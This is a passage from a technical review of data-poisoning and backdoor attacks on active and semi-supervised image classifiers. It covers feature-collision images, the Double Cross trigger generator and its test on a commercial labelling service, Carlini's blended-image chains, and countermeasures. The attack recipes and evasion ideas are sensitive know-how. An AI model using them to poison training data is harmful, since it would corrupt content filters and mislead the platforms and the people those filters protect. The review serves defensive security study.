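| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 1.3% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 100% | 1.6% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| STL-10 | 2 | 86.0% | 12.6% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

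The learner requested exactly as many labels as there were planted items, so the selection rate is also the share of new labels that went to planted items. With a one-layer head, every new label went to a planted item. On CIFAR-10, planted items made up 1.3% of the pool, so the attack increased their share more than seventyfold.

The evidence that the attack reduces accuracy is most convincing on STL-10, where the learner worked well without an attack. The CIFAR-10 and speech classifiers were poor even before the attack, and guessing would score 10%.

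Adding a second layer to the head partly protected the image classifiers. On STL-10, the two-layer learner spent 70 of its 500 new labels on genuine images and reached 70% accuracy. Müller and Böttinger don't explain why. A two-layer head may be able to pick up the small differences that remain between the planted images. For speech, the second layer had almost no effect.

Müller (2022) repeated the STL-10 experiment in a doctoral dissertation, *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data*. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 39.4% with one layer and from 82.4% to 64.5% with two. The selection rates were again 100% and about 83%. These results are within about six points of the first ones, but no independent group appears to have published a replication.

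### Bad data or wasted labels

Müller and Böttinger argue that the planted items ruin the classifier because identical features come with different labels. The items also do harm by using up the labelling budget. After 520 labels, the only genuine images the one-layer learner on STL-10 had seen were its original 20, about two per class.

Wasted labels may account for most of the damage in the one-layer case. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so an item whose features are all zero would change only the constants. The real collisions were approximate, so the planted items must have changed the weights somewhat. Comparing the attacked learner with one that stopped after its first 20 labels would show how large this effect was, but neither the paper nor the dissertation reports that comparison.

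How long the harm lasts depends on whether it came mainly from wasted labels. The experiment ended after 500 requests, just as the one-layer learners ran out of planted items, so their next label would have gone to a genuine image. If wasted labels were the main harm, accuracy should recover as labelling continues, and the attack only delays learning, as in the two-cloud experiment of 2017. But the people most likely to combine active and transfer learning have small budgets, and someone who could afford only 500 labels would have none left for the recovery.

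Attacks on frozen extractors do much less damage when they poison only a small share of the training data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set, with no selection step. Accuracy fell by 29.5 points when the images could look like anything, but by only 2.5 points when they had to resemble normal ones. When the extractor was pretrained on a different data set, the drops were 39.4 and 4.4 points. In the collision attack, the planted STL-10 images looked normal and lowered the one-layer learner's accuracy by 51.5 points, but they made up 96% of its labelled data. The two studies used different methods and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the collision attack's strength comes from the selection rule, which picks planted images for nearly all the labels.

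### Countermeasures

The attack depends on a frozen extractor. Müller and Böttinger report that training the extractor along with the head undid all the damage, although they give no figures. Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues help to explain why. With a frozen extractor, the head could fit a colliding image only by moving its boundary, which turned by 23 degrees on average. When every layer could change, the boundary barely moved, and the early layers instead shifted the planted image's features back among those of its own class. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports that training a model to resist poisoned data also hinders feature collisions.

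Müller and Böttinger don't consider retraining the extractor a satisfactory defence. ResNet-50 has more than 25 million adjustable parameters, far too many to train safely on a few hundred labels. The operator would have to wait until enough labels had accumulated, and by then most of them could have gone to planted items. Müller also tried a more cautious version, letting the extractor change only very slowly, but the one-layer learner still selected every planted item and its accuracy fell to 35.6%.

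Altering the images before they reach the extractor worked much better. The dissertation tested several alterations on STL-10, with these results for the one-layer head:

| Alteration | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Shift right by 3 pixels | 84.1% | 84.4% | 43.6% |
| Add random noise | 79.1% | 77.4% | 46.2% |
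| Swap colour channels | 79.9% | 73.4% | 45.8% |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 67.4% | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Mirror horizontally | 68.7% | 68.8% | 28.6% |

Shifting the image by three pixels restored normal accuracy with almost no downside. Müller suggests that the extractor recognises a horse equally well after the shift, while the attacker's changes work only when exactly aligned with the extractor's filters. The learner still selected planted images at more than three times the random rate, but they no longer did any measurable harm because, without the collision, they were just correctly labelled pictures. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the shift. An attacker who did could search for changes that survive it, for instance by tuning each image in several shifted positions at once.

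An even simpler defence would be to look at the features. When Müller and Böttinger plotted the features of the pool, the genuine items were widely scattered and the planted ones fell on a single point. The operator has already computed these features to run the learner, so searching them for hundreds of near-identical vectors, or for vectors close to zero, would take very little extra work. Neither the paper nor the dissertation tests such a check. An attacker could respond by using several destinations, each with its own mix of classes, or by moving the planted items closer to the genuine data. Both would make the cluster less obvious, but the second would probably weaken the attack, since zero worked best as a destination. A selection rule that avoids near-duplicates would also limit how many items from each cluster were labelled.

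People may be less able than software to notice the attack. Müller and Böttinger say that annotators would find the planted items very hard to detect, and their published examples do look nearly normal. But they used the data sets' own labels in place of a human annotator, so no person judged the 500 items. Even if annotators noticed nothing, an operator with a clean test set would see the effect, because accuracy would stay low while labelling costs kept growing.

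## Double Cross: a hidden pattern that gets its carrier selected

Suppose an advertising platform uses a classifier to block offensive images and sends the images it is unsure about to human annotators. An attacker uploads harmless advertisements overlaid with a faint noise pattern. The noise makes the classifier unsure, so the images go to the annotators, who see nothing wrong and mark them "acceptable". The classifier retrains on these answers and learns to associate the noise with "acceptable". The attacker can then lay the same noise over a racist advertisement, and the classifier lets it through.

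Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use this example to introduce Double Cross, their backdoor attack on active learning. The attack gets its name because the attacker must manipulate both the learning algorithm and the annotators. Unlike the feature-collision attack, Double Cross leaves accuracy on ordinary images unchanged, and the attacker can reuse one trigger on any number of forbidden images.

### An outsider with two kinds of access

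The attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture or parameters and can't influence the annotators. They can have the model classify images and can submit unlabelled images that it may select for labelling. A grey-box attacker sees the model's confidence scores and knows the selection rule, while a black-box attacker sees only predicted classes and doesn't know the rule.

The attacker first designs a trigger by querying the victim, then adds it to images that belong to the target class and submits them. For example, someone who wants other pictures to pass as Rottweilers submits photographs of Rottweilers with the trigger added. "Rottweiler" is the correct label for these photographs, so the annotators only have to overlook the added noise, although Sanchez Vicarte's group describe the attack as misleading them.

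The victim in the experiments receives images in a stream and requests a label whenever the margin between its two highest confidences is below 0.3. Suppose it sees an ordinary photograph of a Rottweiler and assigns 0.96 to Rottweiler and 0.02 to the next most likely breed. The margin is 0.94, so no annotator sees the photograph. If the trigger changes the confidences to 0.48 and 0.30, the margin falls to 0.18 and the photograph goes to an annotator.

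Most earlier backdoor triggers would fail at the selection step. A common trigger is a small square in the corner of the image, and a classifier will usually still recognise a cat with high confidence when the square is there. Earlier clean-label attacks could use such triggers because they had no selection step. In Double Cross, the pattern the attacker wants the model to learn also makes the model uncertain about the image. This removes much of the conflict that Zhi and colleagues later described between making an image harmful and getting it selected.

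Low confidence probably also helps the model learn the trigger. In standard training, each labelled image raises the model's score for the correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current confidence in that class. For the photograph above, 1 − p is 0.04 without the trigger and 0.52 with it, so the triggered version raises the score about thirteen times as much.

### How the attacker finds the trigger

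The attacker trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into a pattern of noise the size of an image. In each step, the generator produces a trigger tᵢ for every image xᵢ in a batch, and the attacker adds the two together pixel by pixel. Training then adjusts the generator to reduce the loss

L = Σ m(tᵢ) + (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ + tᵢ),

where m penalises triggers of the wrong size and s penalises images that the victim would be unlikely to select. The first sum covers the whole batch. The second covers only the n images whose triggers are already an acceptable size.

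The size of a trigger is its length as a vector, ‖t‖. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the attacker aimed for a length of 20. The penalty m is zero between 10 and 30 and positive outside that range. The upper limit keeps the trigger faint. Without the lower limit, the generator could meet the size requirement by shrinking the trigger to nothing, which would leave the model nothing to learn. The attacker can choose both limits by looking at some examples, without contacting the victim.

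If a trigger is the wrong size, the attacker skips the query for that image. Otherwise, they send the altered image to the victim and calculate s from the response.

**In the grey-box version**, s is 100 times the margin:

s = 100 × (p₁ − p₂).

Suppose a batch has four images, one of which has an oversized trigger, and the victim's margins on the other three are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.4, so the second part of the loss is 40. The generator can lower this loss by finding noise that brings the victim's top two classes closer together. The victim uses this same margin to choose which images to label, so the attacker is directly optimizing the selection criterion.

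**In the black-box version**, the attacker can't see the margin and uses mistakes as a stand-in for uncertainty, because a classifier that gets an image wrong is probably not very sure of it. The penalty s is 10 if the victim still recognises the image's true class and 0 if it doesn't. To train the generator this way, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues adapted an existing method for fooling already-trained classifiers using only queries. That method computed a separate alteration for each image, whereas Double Cross needs one pattern that works on many.

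The stand-in can fail in both directions. If the victim gives a Rottweiler's true class 0.05 and another breed 0.90, s is 0 because the prediction is wrong, but the margin is 0.85, so the victim would not select the image. If it gives the true class 0.45 and the other breed 0.40, s is 10 because the prediction is correct, but the margin is only 0.05, so the image would go to an annotator. The first failure wastes an image, but the second does the attacker no harm because the victim selects the image anyway.

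The loss sums the size penalties but averages the selection penalties, so one badly sized trigger counts for much more than one image that the victim would ignore. This makes sense because the attacker can submit another image if the victim ignores one, but a visible trigger could alert an annotator to the whole attack.

### One trigger for every image

Once the generator is trained, the attacker adds the same trigger, a noise pattern, to every image they submit. An annotator sees a varied set of Rottweilers.

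When the victim retrains on these images, it can correct its low confidence by learning either to ignore the noise or to treat it as evidence for "Rottweiler". Only the second creates a backdoor. The noise appears only on images labelled "Rottweiler", so relying on it causes no training errors. If the same noise also appeared on cats and lorries, relying on it would cause errors, and the model would do better to ignore it. A different pattern on each photograph would make this shortcut much harder to learn.

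The black-box loss also helps to rule out noise alone as the explanation for the attack's success. Strong noise can sometimes push images into a particular class without any poisoning, but the black-box generator is trained to find noise that makes the victim *stop* recognising members of the target class. Before retraining, the trigger therefore tends to count against the class that the attacker later wants the victim to predict, and retraining must reverse this effect.

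At test time, the attacker makes the trigger stronger than it was during training. Sanchez Vicarte's group describe strength with a scale factor, so a trigger at scale 5 is twice as bright as one at 2.5. During training, the noise has to be faint enough for an annotator to overlook. No annotator checks the image at test time, so the attacker can raise the scale to get a more reliable response. For one target class on ImageNet, the group trained at 2.5 and tested at scales up to 10. Heavy noise is riskier in practice, because people who see the advertisement might notice it, and some might report it.

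Later research supports the idea that a backdoor learned from a faint trigger responds to a strong one. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied trigger strength separately in training and testing for seven types of backdoor attack. Models trained on a weak trigger usually responded to stronger ones at least as well as models trained on the strong trigger itself. In one digit classifier trained on a very faint trigger, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time when the test trigger was equally faint, which is no better than chance, and 35.5% of the time when the test trigger was at full strength. Training on a strong trigger and testing with a weak one worked less well. Lin and colleagues did not test Double Cross, and their attacks had no selection step.

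Image compression and other routine processing can weaken a trigger before it reaches the classifier. A test trigger much stronger than the one used in training can lose some strength this way and still activate the backdoor.

### Results on ImageNet

The main experiments attacked ResNet50, a standard image classifier that identifies 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers chose twelve of the 1,000 classes at random as targets. After retraining, the model assigned more than 90% of test images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class and was as accurate as before on normal images.

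Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stress how few planted images the attack took. In the Rottweiler experiment, with a training scale of 2.5, the victim selected 778 triggered images and trained on them along with about 1.2 million others. The triggered images made up 0.06% of the training data.

The share of the target class is much larger. An average ImageNet class has 1,282 training images, so 778 images would be about 60% of the class. The model learns what a Rottweiler looks like mainly from images with that label, so if more than half of them carry the same noise, the noise becomes one of the most dependable signs of the class.

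The training set may not have included the clean originals of the triggered photographs. According to Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, the researchers put the trigger on all the images of the target class, checked which ones the victim would select, and removed the clean original of each poisoned image. An outside attacker can add pictures of Rottweilers but can't delete the platform's own. If the originals stayed in the training set, triggered images would make up about 38% of the class instead of 60%, and the backdoor might be weaker.

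The attack was also harder in the experiment than it would be in practice. The planted images were altered versions of photographs the victim had already trained on, and classifiers are usually more confident about those than about new ones. An outsider with fresh photographs of Rottweilers might therefore get more of them selected.

Simple noise also worked fairly well, succeeding about 60% of the time for the same target class when it was about as hard to see as the learned trigger. An attacker can presumably make such noise without querying the victim, so a usable backdoor might be possible with no queries at all. The learned trigger gave the grey-box attacker a higher success rate with less visible noise, but the black-box attacker had to accept a lower success rate to keep the trigger faint.

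#### Fewer images, or more rounds

The researchers then limited how many triggered images the victim could train on. The attack was less successful when they allowed only 256 or 512 in a single round of retraining, although its success was still fairly high with 512. Two rounds of 256 worked better than one round of 512.

In another experiment, with "toy terrier" as the target, the attack again reached a high success rate using a fainter trigger, whose effect built up over as many as 14 rounds. An attacker who can wait longer can therefore be stealthier, by planting fewer images per round or making the noise harder to see. The attacker had to keep supplying triggered images because the victim discarded each one after a single use, whereas the victim of ordinary data poisoning usually trains on the same poisoned images many times.

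Repeated rounds also create a difficulty that the feature-collision attack avoided, because nothing keeps the victim uncertain about the Double Cross images. As the victim learns to associate the noise with "Rottweiler", it should become more confident about Rottweilers with the noise, and their margins should rise towards the threshold until the victim stops selecting them. By then the attacker may no longer need them, but if retraining on clean data later weakened the backdoor, the victim would become uncertain about these images again and the attacker could resume.

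The same confidence helps hide a finished backdoor. If the filter classifies a racist advertisement as acceptable with high confidence, the margin is large, so the active learner is unlikely to select it for annotation. The operator would probably learn of the error only from outside the labelling process, for example through complaints.

### Smaller pictures, smaller successes

Success rates were lower on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two collections of small images. SVHN contains house-number digits from street photographs. For both collections, the researchers reported only the black-box version and targeted each of the ten classes in turn. The average attack success rate was 67.67% on CIFAR-10 and 48.14% on SVHN, even after 50 rounds of retraining.

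The number of triggered images varied greatly between the data sets:

| Data set | Triggered images per round | Share of target class | Share of all training images | Rounds | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Rottweiler | 778 | about 60% | 0.06% | 1 | above 90% for ImageNet overall |
| CIFAR-10, average | 28 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 50 | 67.67% |
| SVHN, average | 283 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 50 | 48.14% |

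The CIFAR-10 result shows that the trigger doesn't need to appear on most images of the target class. It appeared on fewer than one in 170 of them in each round, and the backdoor still worked on two thirds of the test images. But the victim trained on about 1,400 triggered images over the 50 rounds, nearly twice as many as in the Rottweiler experiment.

Published comparisons of these poisoning rates can be misleading. Mendez contrasts 0.1% for ImageNet with as much as 4.2% for SVHN, but the ImageNet figure is a share of all the training images and the SVHN figure is a share of one class. As a share of the whole data set, the SVHN rate is about 0.4%.

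If the attacker did try the trigger on every image in the target class, as Mendez describes, the table also gives a rough selection rate. The victim selected about 60% of the triggered Rottweilers but only 0.6% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 95% accurate and had only ten classes, so it was probably confident about most images even with noise on them. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and a little noise may make a classifier unsure of the breed. To get 28 images into training at a selection rate of 0.6%, an attacker would have to submit 5,000 in every round. A platform might notice that much material from one source, even if each image looked normal.

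Image size is another likely reason for the weaker results. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that effective noise is harder to hide in small images, as earlier studies had found. ResNet50 normally takes images 224 pixels wide, while CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. The larger image has 49 times as many pixels, so a trigger of the same overall length can be seven times fainter at each pixel. To keep the noise faint on the small images, the researchers used a training scale of 0.75 and a test scale of 1.125. They also kept the test trigger's length, on average, below 16% of a clean image's length.

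The attack's success rate also varied by target class. On CIFAR-10, it was 85% for "airplane", 71% for "truck" and 68% for "deer". On SVHN, it was 67% for the digit 1 and 53% for the digit 2. The researchers had tuned the size limits and the training scale on a single CIFAR-10 class, cats, and used the same values for everything else. An attacker who tuned them for the target class might do better.

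The size of the victim model had no consistent effect on the attack's success rate, which was 82%, 73%, 64% and 78% against versions of the same CIFAR-10 classifier with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers, respectively. Each attack used a generator trained against the version it targeted, so these results don't show whether a trigger made for one model would work on another.

### Half a million queries

Training the generator for one ImageNet target took up to about 520,000 queries to the victim. That is 1,300 queries for each of the 400 training passes, or roughly one per photograph in an ImageNet class. The actual number was lower because the attacker skipped images whose triggers were the wrong size. At one query per second, 520,000 queries would take six days.

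The critics of the 2014 attack objected that an outsider would need to probe the system heavily after every label. Double Cross needs far more queries than that in total, but it makes them before planting anything and can then reuse the same trigger for several rounds. Mendez considers the generator impractical for attackers with limited resources, partly because of the number of queries.

The attacker can stop training the generator early. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that the victim could often still learn a trigger from an unfinished generator, but the trigger was easier to see. A few runs produced good triggers with few queries, though this depended heavily on the generator's random starting values.

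The threat model treats querying the victim and submitting images for training as separate activities. This fits a company that sells access to a classifier, but it fits the advertising filter less well, because an outsider would probably learn whether the filter accepts an image only by uploading it as an advertisement. Every query would then also be a submission. The attacker would upload hundreds of thousands of noisy images, including early ones with clumsy triggers, and those the filter was least certain about would go straight to the annotators. Some might begin to teach the filter a trigger that the attacker later abandons, and the volume of uploads could expose the attack before its second stage.

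A filter with only two answers would also make the black-box stand-in less useful. If the attacker searches for noise that makes the filter reject harmless advertisements, the filter will reject some of the altered images with confidence. It would block these, and no annotator would see them. The experiments used 10 or 1,000 classes and did not test a two-way filter.

### Only one selection rule

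All the experiments used margin selection, which the researchers chose because it is common and takes little computation. They acknowledge that a grey-box attacker who optimises for the wrong selection rule might do worse. The black-box attacker doesn't use knowledge of the rule, which suggests that the attack could work against other rules, but it too was tested only on a victim that selects by margin. Zhi and colleagues' images, which were tuned for entropy selection, did much worse against margin selection. It is not known whether images tuned for margin would do equally badly against entropy.

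The stream setting also makes selection easier, because a planted image doesn't have to outscore other images, as it would in a pool. A classifier that misclassifies a quarter of ImageNet will be unsure about many genuine photographs, so a learner that could request labels for only the most uncertain images in a pool might never select the planted ones. The researchers expect the attack to work on pools too, but did not test this. Their threshold in the stream setting was fairly strict, and raising it let more triggered images through.

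### Training the victim to ignore small changes

The researchers tried one defence, adversarially robust training. Like ordinary training, it teaches a model to classify each image correctly, but it also teaches the model to give the same answer after any small change to the image, up to a chosen size ε. A model trained this way should rely more on an object's shape and less on faint noise, so it should tend to ignore the trigger in triggered images instead of learning it.

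The test started with a CIFAR-10 model that others had robustly trained with ε = 0.5, and the robust training continued in every round. This setting reduces normal accuracy from 95% to 90%, while ε = 1.0 would have reduced it to 81%.

They then searched for the size limits that would make the attack most successful. The attack succeeded 15.5% of the time with a trigger scale of 0.75 and 50 rounds of retraining, and 23.2% of the time with a scale of 1 and 20 rounds. They thought more rounds could add 1 to 10 percentage points to the second figure. The attack had succeeded more than 60% of the time against ordinary models on the same data set.

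Robust training therefore prevented most of the misclassifications but did not remove the backdoor. A model with 90% accuracy misclassifies 10% of images, and if these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 1% of images would end up in any particular one, far below the 15.5% rate here. That rate could also be enough for an attacker with many advertisements to place. If each upload had an independent 15.5% chance of getting through, ten uploads would give the attacker an 81% chance of placing at least one.

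The attacker had to accept triggers that were somewhat visible at these scales. The original object was still easy to recognise, but an attentive annotator might have stopped some of the images. Robust training protects only against changes up to ε, and a trigger can be larger than that without hiding the object. The defender could raise ε to cover larger triggers, but would lose more accuracy. Robust training was not tested on ImageNet because the published robust models were at least 20 points less accurate than ordinary ones.

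This comparison is only a rough measure of the defence. The triggers used against the robust and ordinary victims had different settings, and one of the two robust runs had fewer than half as many rounds. The researchers describe it as a brief experiment. It covered one data set and one value of ε, so it doesn't show how much protection a defender could gain for each point of accuracy lost.

Double Cross left several other defences untested. An operator could alter incoming images slightly to disrupt the trigger, as Müller did against feature collisions. But a trigger that the victim has learned from hundreds of different photographs may be less fragile than a collision, and an attacker can strengthen it at test time. Methods for finding backdoors in finished models might also work, since a model attacked this way behaves much like any other backdoored model. Very faint triggers could be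 harder to find, though.

The researchers also considered filtering out anomalous images before training, but argued that such a filter could discard the novel material that active learning is meant to find. Mendez cites their experiments as evidence that typical anomaly detectors fail against the attack, but the researchers' discussion of defences reports no test of such detectors and leaves the design of a suitable filter to future work. No one inspected the images during these simulations, although the researchers ran a separate test with paid annotators.

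## Double Cross on a commercial labelling service

Double Cross works only if people give the triggered images the label the attacker wants. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assumed this in their simulations, and tested it in June 2020 by paying workers to label some of the images. They used Amazon SageMaker, a cloud platform for building machine-learning models that includes a labelling service called Ground Truth. The victim was their own ResNet50 classifier, so the attack couldn't affect any other customer, and an ethics board approved the study.

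### Getting past the default threshold

The researchers connected their own model to Amazon's labelling tools, as any customer could, and kept the default settings where possible. By default, the service selected items by margin. Images with a margin below 0.5 went to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The model labelled the other images itself, and these also joined the training data for the next round, whereas a standard active learner would have left them out.

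Every triggered image passed selection. This was almost certain in advance because the researchers reused images from their simulation, where the victim was also a ResNet50 and the threshold was stricter, at 0.3. The useful finding is that the commercial service's default setting was easier to pass than the simulated one.

A low margin doesn't guarantee that a person will label an item, though. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes this kind of set-up in its guide *Bring your own model for Amazon SageMaker labeling workflows with active learning*. People label only a subset of the low-confidence items, and the standard code apparently picks that subset at random. Suppose a pool of 10,000 items includes 100 planted ones, and the model is unsure about 1,000 items, including all the planted ones. If people label a random sample of those 1,000, about 10% of the items they label will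 be planted. That is ten times the planted share of the pool, but the attacker can't raise it further by making the model even less sure about the planted items.

### What the workers answered

The researchers made two sets of 500 images, one with grey-box triggers and one with black-box triggers. Both sets used the same photographs, 100 from each of five classes: recreational vehicle (RV), Rottweiler, crayfish, hummingbird and great grey owl. In each of the first three classes, 35 photographs carried a trigger, so each set had 105 triggered images and 395 clean ones.

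Workers saw one image at a time and chose one of the five classes or "unsure". Three workers labelled each image. Amazon's guidelines for preparing such tasks didn't mention malicious items, so the researchers didn't warn the workers about them. All 3,000 answers arrived in less than an hour.

Over both sets, 98.1% of the triggered images received the label the attacker wanted, and 99.1% of the clean images received the correct label. The results for the three target classes were:

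| Class | Trigger | Clean images labelled correctly | Triggered images given the attacker's label | Triggered images marked "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RV | Grey-box | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Rottweiler | Grey-box | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Crayfish | Grey-box | 100% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| RV | Black-box | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Rottweiler | Black-box | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Crayfish | Black-box | 100% | 91.4% | 8.6% |

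The attack failed to get its label on four of the 210 triggered images, one with the grey-box trigger and three with the black-box trigger. All four were crayfish marked "unsure". No triggered image ended up in a wrong class.

The attack could succeed even if workers noticed the noise. The pattern in one published example is visible when enlarged, but nobody asked the workers whether an image looked altered. A worker who saw the noise could still be sure that the picture showed a Rottweiler, and so would have no reason to choose "unsure". Sanchez Vicarte's group considered teaching annotators to recognise triggers, but the pattern is hard to describe in advance because an attacker can change it.

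The task was also easier than labelling all of ImageNet, because the five classes look nothing alike. Anyone who recognised a dog could choose "Rottweiler" without knowing the breed. Noise might cause more mistakes if labellers had to choose among many similar breeds.

The researchers did not retrain the victim on the workers' labels. The success rates above 90% come from the simulation, and the SageMaker test adds evidence only about selection and labelling. The researchers also seem to have tested these two steps separately, since workers labelled all 1,000 images, including clean ones that the model would probably have labelled itself.

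Labelling errors alone would hardly have weakened the attack. At the rate seen here, the attacker would lose about 15 of the 778 triggered images in the Rottweiler experiment. A complete run on SageMaker could still have differed, because the service would also have added clean Rottweilers that the model had labelled confidently, diluting the triggered ones.

### The service since 2020

Nobody can now repeat the test in its original form. Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, and according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), Mechanical Turk workers are no longer available for Ground Truth jobs. Ground Truth stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Existing customers can still use it with their own staff or a labelling company.

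As of August 2026, the service still sent uncertain items to people, but its built-in version didn't use a fixed margin. According to AWS's *Automate data labeling*, people first label a random sample, part of which serves as a validation set. The service trains a model and compares its predictions with the human labels in the validation set. For image and text classification, it looks for a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of the model's labels should match what people would have chosen. The model labels everything above that threshold, and people label some of the low-confidence items. The service repeats these steps, with a new threshold each time, until it has labelled everything or reaches a limit such as the customer's budget.

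An attacker can't know this threshold in advance, but an item for which the model has very low confidence should usually fall below it. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the built-in feature doesn't work with labelling jobs that accept a continuous stream of new items. An outsider would have to get planted items into the data set before the job began. Customers who bring their own model can write their own selection rule, so the attack's chance of success against them depends on that rule.

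### Labels that no person checks

Automatic labelling gives an attacker a second route into the training data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that an attacker could design a trigger that makes the model confidently assign the planted image to the attacker's class. The model would then label the image itself, without a person seeing it. They did not test this because active learners don't usually train on labels they produced themselves.

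The older corner-square triggers, which rarely get past a standard active learner's selection rule, could also work by this route. If a photograph of a Rottweiler carried such a square, the service that the researchers describe would probably label it "Rottweiler" and train on it. The attacker wouldn't need to make the model uncertain or hide the square from an annotator. Selection here determines only who labels an item, so it no longer keeps carelessly made items out of the training data.

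A model learns less from a label it already predicts with confidence, so an attacker would probably need to plant more items than in Double Cross.

The 95% accuracy target might not catch these items. In AWS's *Annotate data for less with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, a worked example with 1,000 photographs of birds, the service sets its threshold on 200 human-labelled images, on the assumption that the model's labels will be just as good on the rest. Planted items can break this assumption because the attacker designs them to be unlike genuine ones. If they made up 0.5% of the data, a random validation set of 1,000 items would contain about five. A model that confidently mislabelled all five but labelled 97% of the others correctly would still score 96.5% overall.

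The harm the second route could do depends on which labels the model trains on. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report that SageMaker included the model's own labels when retraining it. AWS says the built-in service updates the model only with human labels, and the bird example does the same. The two accounts may describe different versions of the service.

Even if the labelling model never trains on its own labels, the customer receives a data set that contains them. In the bird example, the model labelled 392 of the 1,000 photographs, which cut the cost by 27%. A customer who trains another model on the finished data set would also train it on any planted items.

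### A chain of guessed labels

Carlini studied attacks on modern semi-supervised learning, in which a model guesses labels for unlabelled items and uses those guesses as it continues to train. The attacker can add only unlabelled images and wants the finished model to misclassify one particular image. This goal is narrower than that of Double Cross, whose trigger works on many images.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a certain photograph of a truck as a bird. Adding the photograph to the unlabelled data isn't enough, because the model will probably guess "truck". The attacker therefore also adds a series of images that change gradually from a bird into the truck. If x′ is a bird photograph from the labelled data and x* is the truck, each planted image is

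x(α) = (1 − α)x′ + αx*,

where α runs from 0 (the bird) to 1 (the truck).

The model soon learns to classify x′ as a bird, because that image has a label. The first blend looks almost the same, so the model confidently classifies it as a bird too. UDA, one of the methods Carlini tested, treats the model's guess as a real label once its confidence reaches 0.95. The model then trains on the first blend as a bird, which makes it more confident about the second, and so on along the series. In one training run, the model recognised the starting image after about ten passes through the data and misclassified the target by the 80th.

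The blends must be close enough together for the label to spread from each one to the next. Carlini tried eleven ways of spacing them, and the best spacing put three times as many blends near the starting image as near the target. When there were too few near the target, the label typically spread about 90% of the way and stopped.

With about 50 planted images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10, and only 40 labelled ones, the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch, the most accurate method Carlini tested. Across three methods and three data sets, it succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the data poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. The models remained as accurate as before on other images. Each combination of method, data set and poisoning rate had only eight attempts, because training was slow.

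The attacker normally needs to know one of the labelled images. Without that knowledge, and with 1% of the data poisoned, the attack made the model classify the target as the attacker's chosen class about half the time. In the other attempts, the model still misclassified the target, but as a different class.

More accurate training methods were more vulnerable, probably because they learn more from unlabelled data. The attack rarely worked on older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Having more labels sometimes made the attack less successful. Its success rate against the MixMatch method on CIFAR-10 fell from five in eight with 40 labels to one in eight with 4,000, but against FixMatch it stayed at seven in eight.

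An active learner that labels some items automatically would be harder to attack this way. The label can pass along the series only if the model trains on its own guesses, so a service that updates its model using only human labels should stop the attack near the start. Even if the model did train on its guesses, it would probably be unsure about some blends in the middle and send them to people. Anyone who labelled one of those blends "truck" or rejected it could stop the label from passing any further. Neither Carlini nor Sanchez Vicarte's group tested this combination.

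### Finding the planted chain

Carlini proposes using software to pick out a few suspicious items, which an operator can remove or have people check, because reviewing every unlabelled item by hand would defeat the purpose of semi-supervised learning. The reviewers wouldn't need to label the items precisely. Judging whether an image looks anything like a dog takes much less expertise than identifying the breed.

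Simple blends are easy to find because they lie on a straight line between two images. Carlini's search found them in less than ten minutes on a graphics processor. A more general check, which groups similar images and removes the largest group, also stopped the attack. But both checks compare pixels, so an attacker can make the images harder to match by shifting them slightly or changing their colours. The attacker can also use an image generator to produce a more natural series of pictures. When Carlini did this with 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

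Carlini's other defence looks at how the model's guesses change during training. A genuine image tends to be influenced by many others, whereas a planted one mostly follows its neighbours in the series. The operator records the model's confidences for every unlabelled item after each pass through the data. If Δₖ(u) is the change in the confidences for item u between passes k and k + 1, the check is essentially

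D(u, v) = Σ ‖Δₖ(u) − Δₖ₊₁(v)‖²,

where the sum runs over the passes. A small D means that v tends to change in the same way as u, one pass later. The operator averages D over each item's five closest matches and removes the items with the lowest averages.

In a typical run, genuine images scored about 0.02 on average, while every planted image scored below 0.0002. When the attack had succeeded, the check flagged every planted image and no genuine ones. When the attack had failed, the check still flagged every planted image, but also about 0.1% of the genuine ones. The genuine images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, and removing those usually doesn't make a model less accurate.

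The defence roughly doubles training time, because the operator trains once to find the planted images and again without them. Carlini expects future attacks to get past it. An attacker might plant images that also respond to many genuine ones, but that could make it harder to control which label the planted images receive.

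## Two studies from 2025 on how much being selected matters

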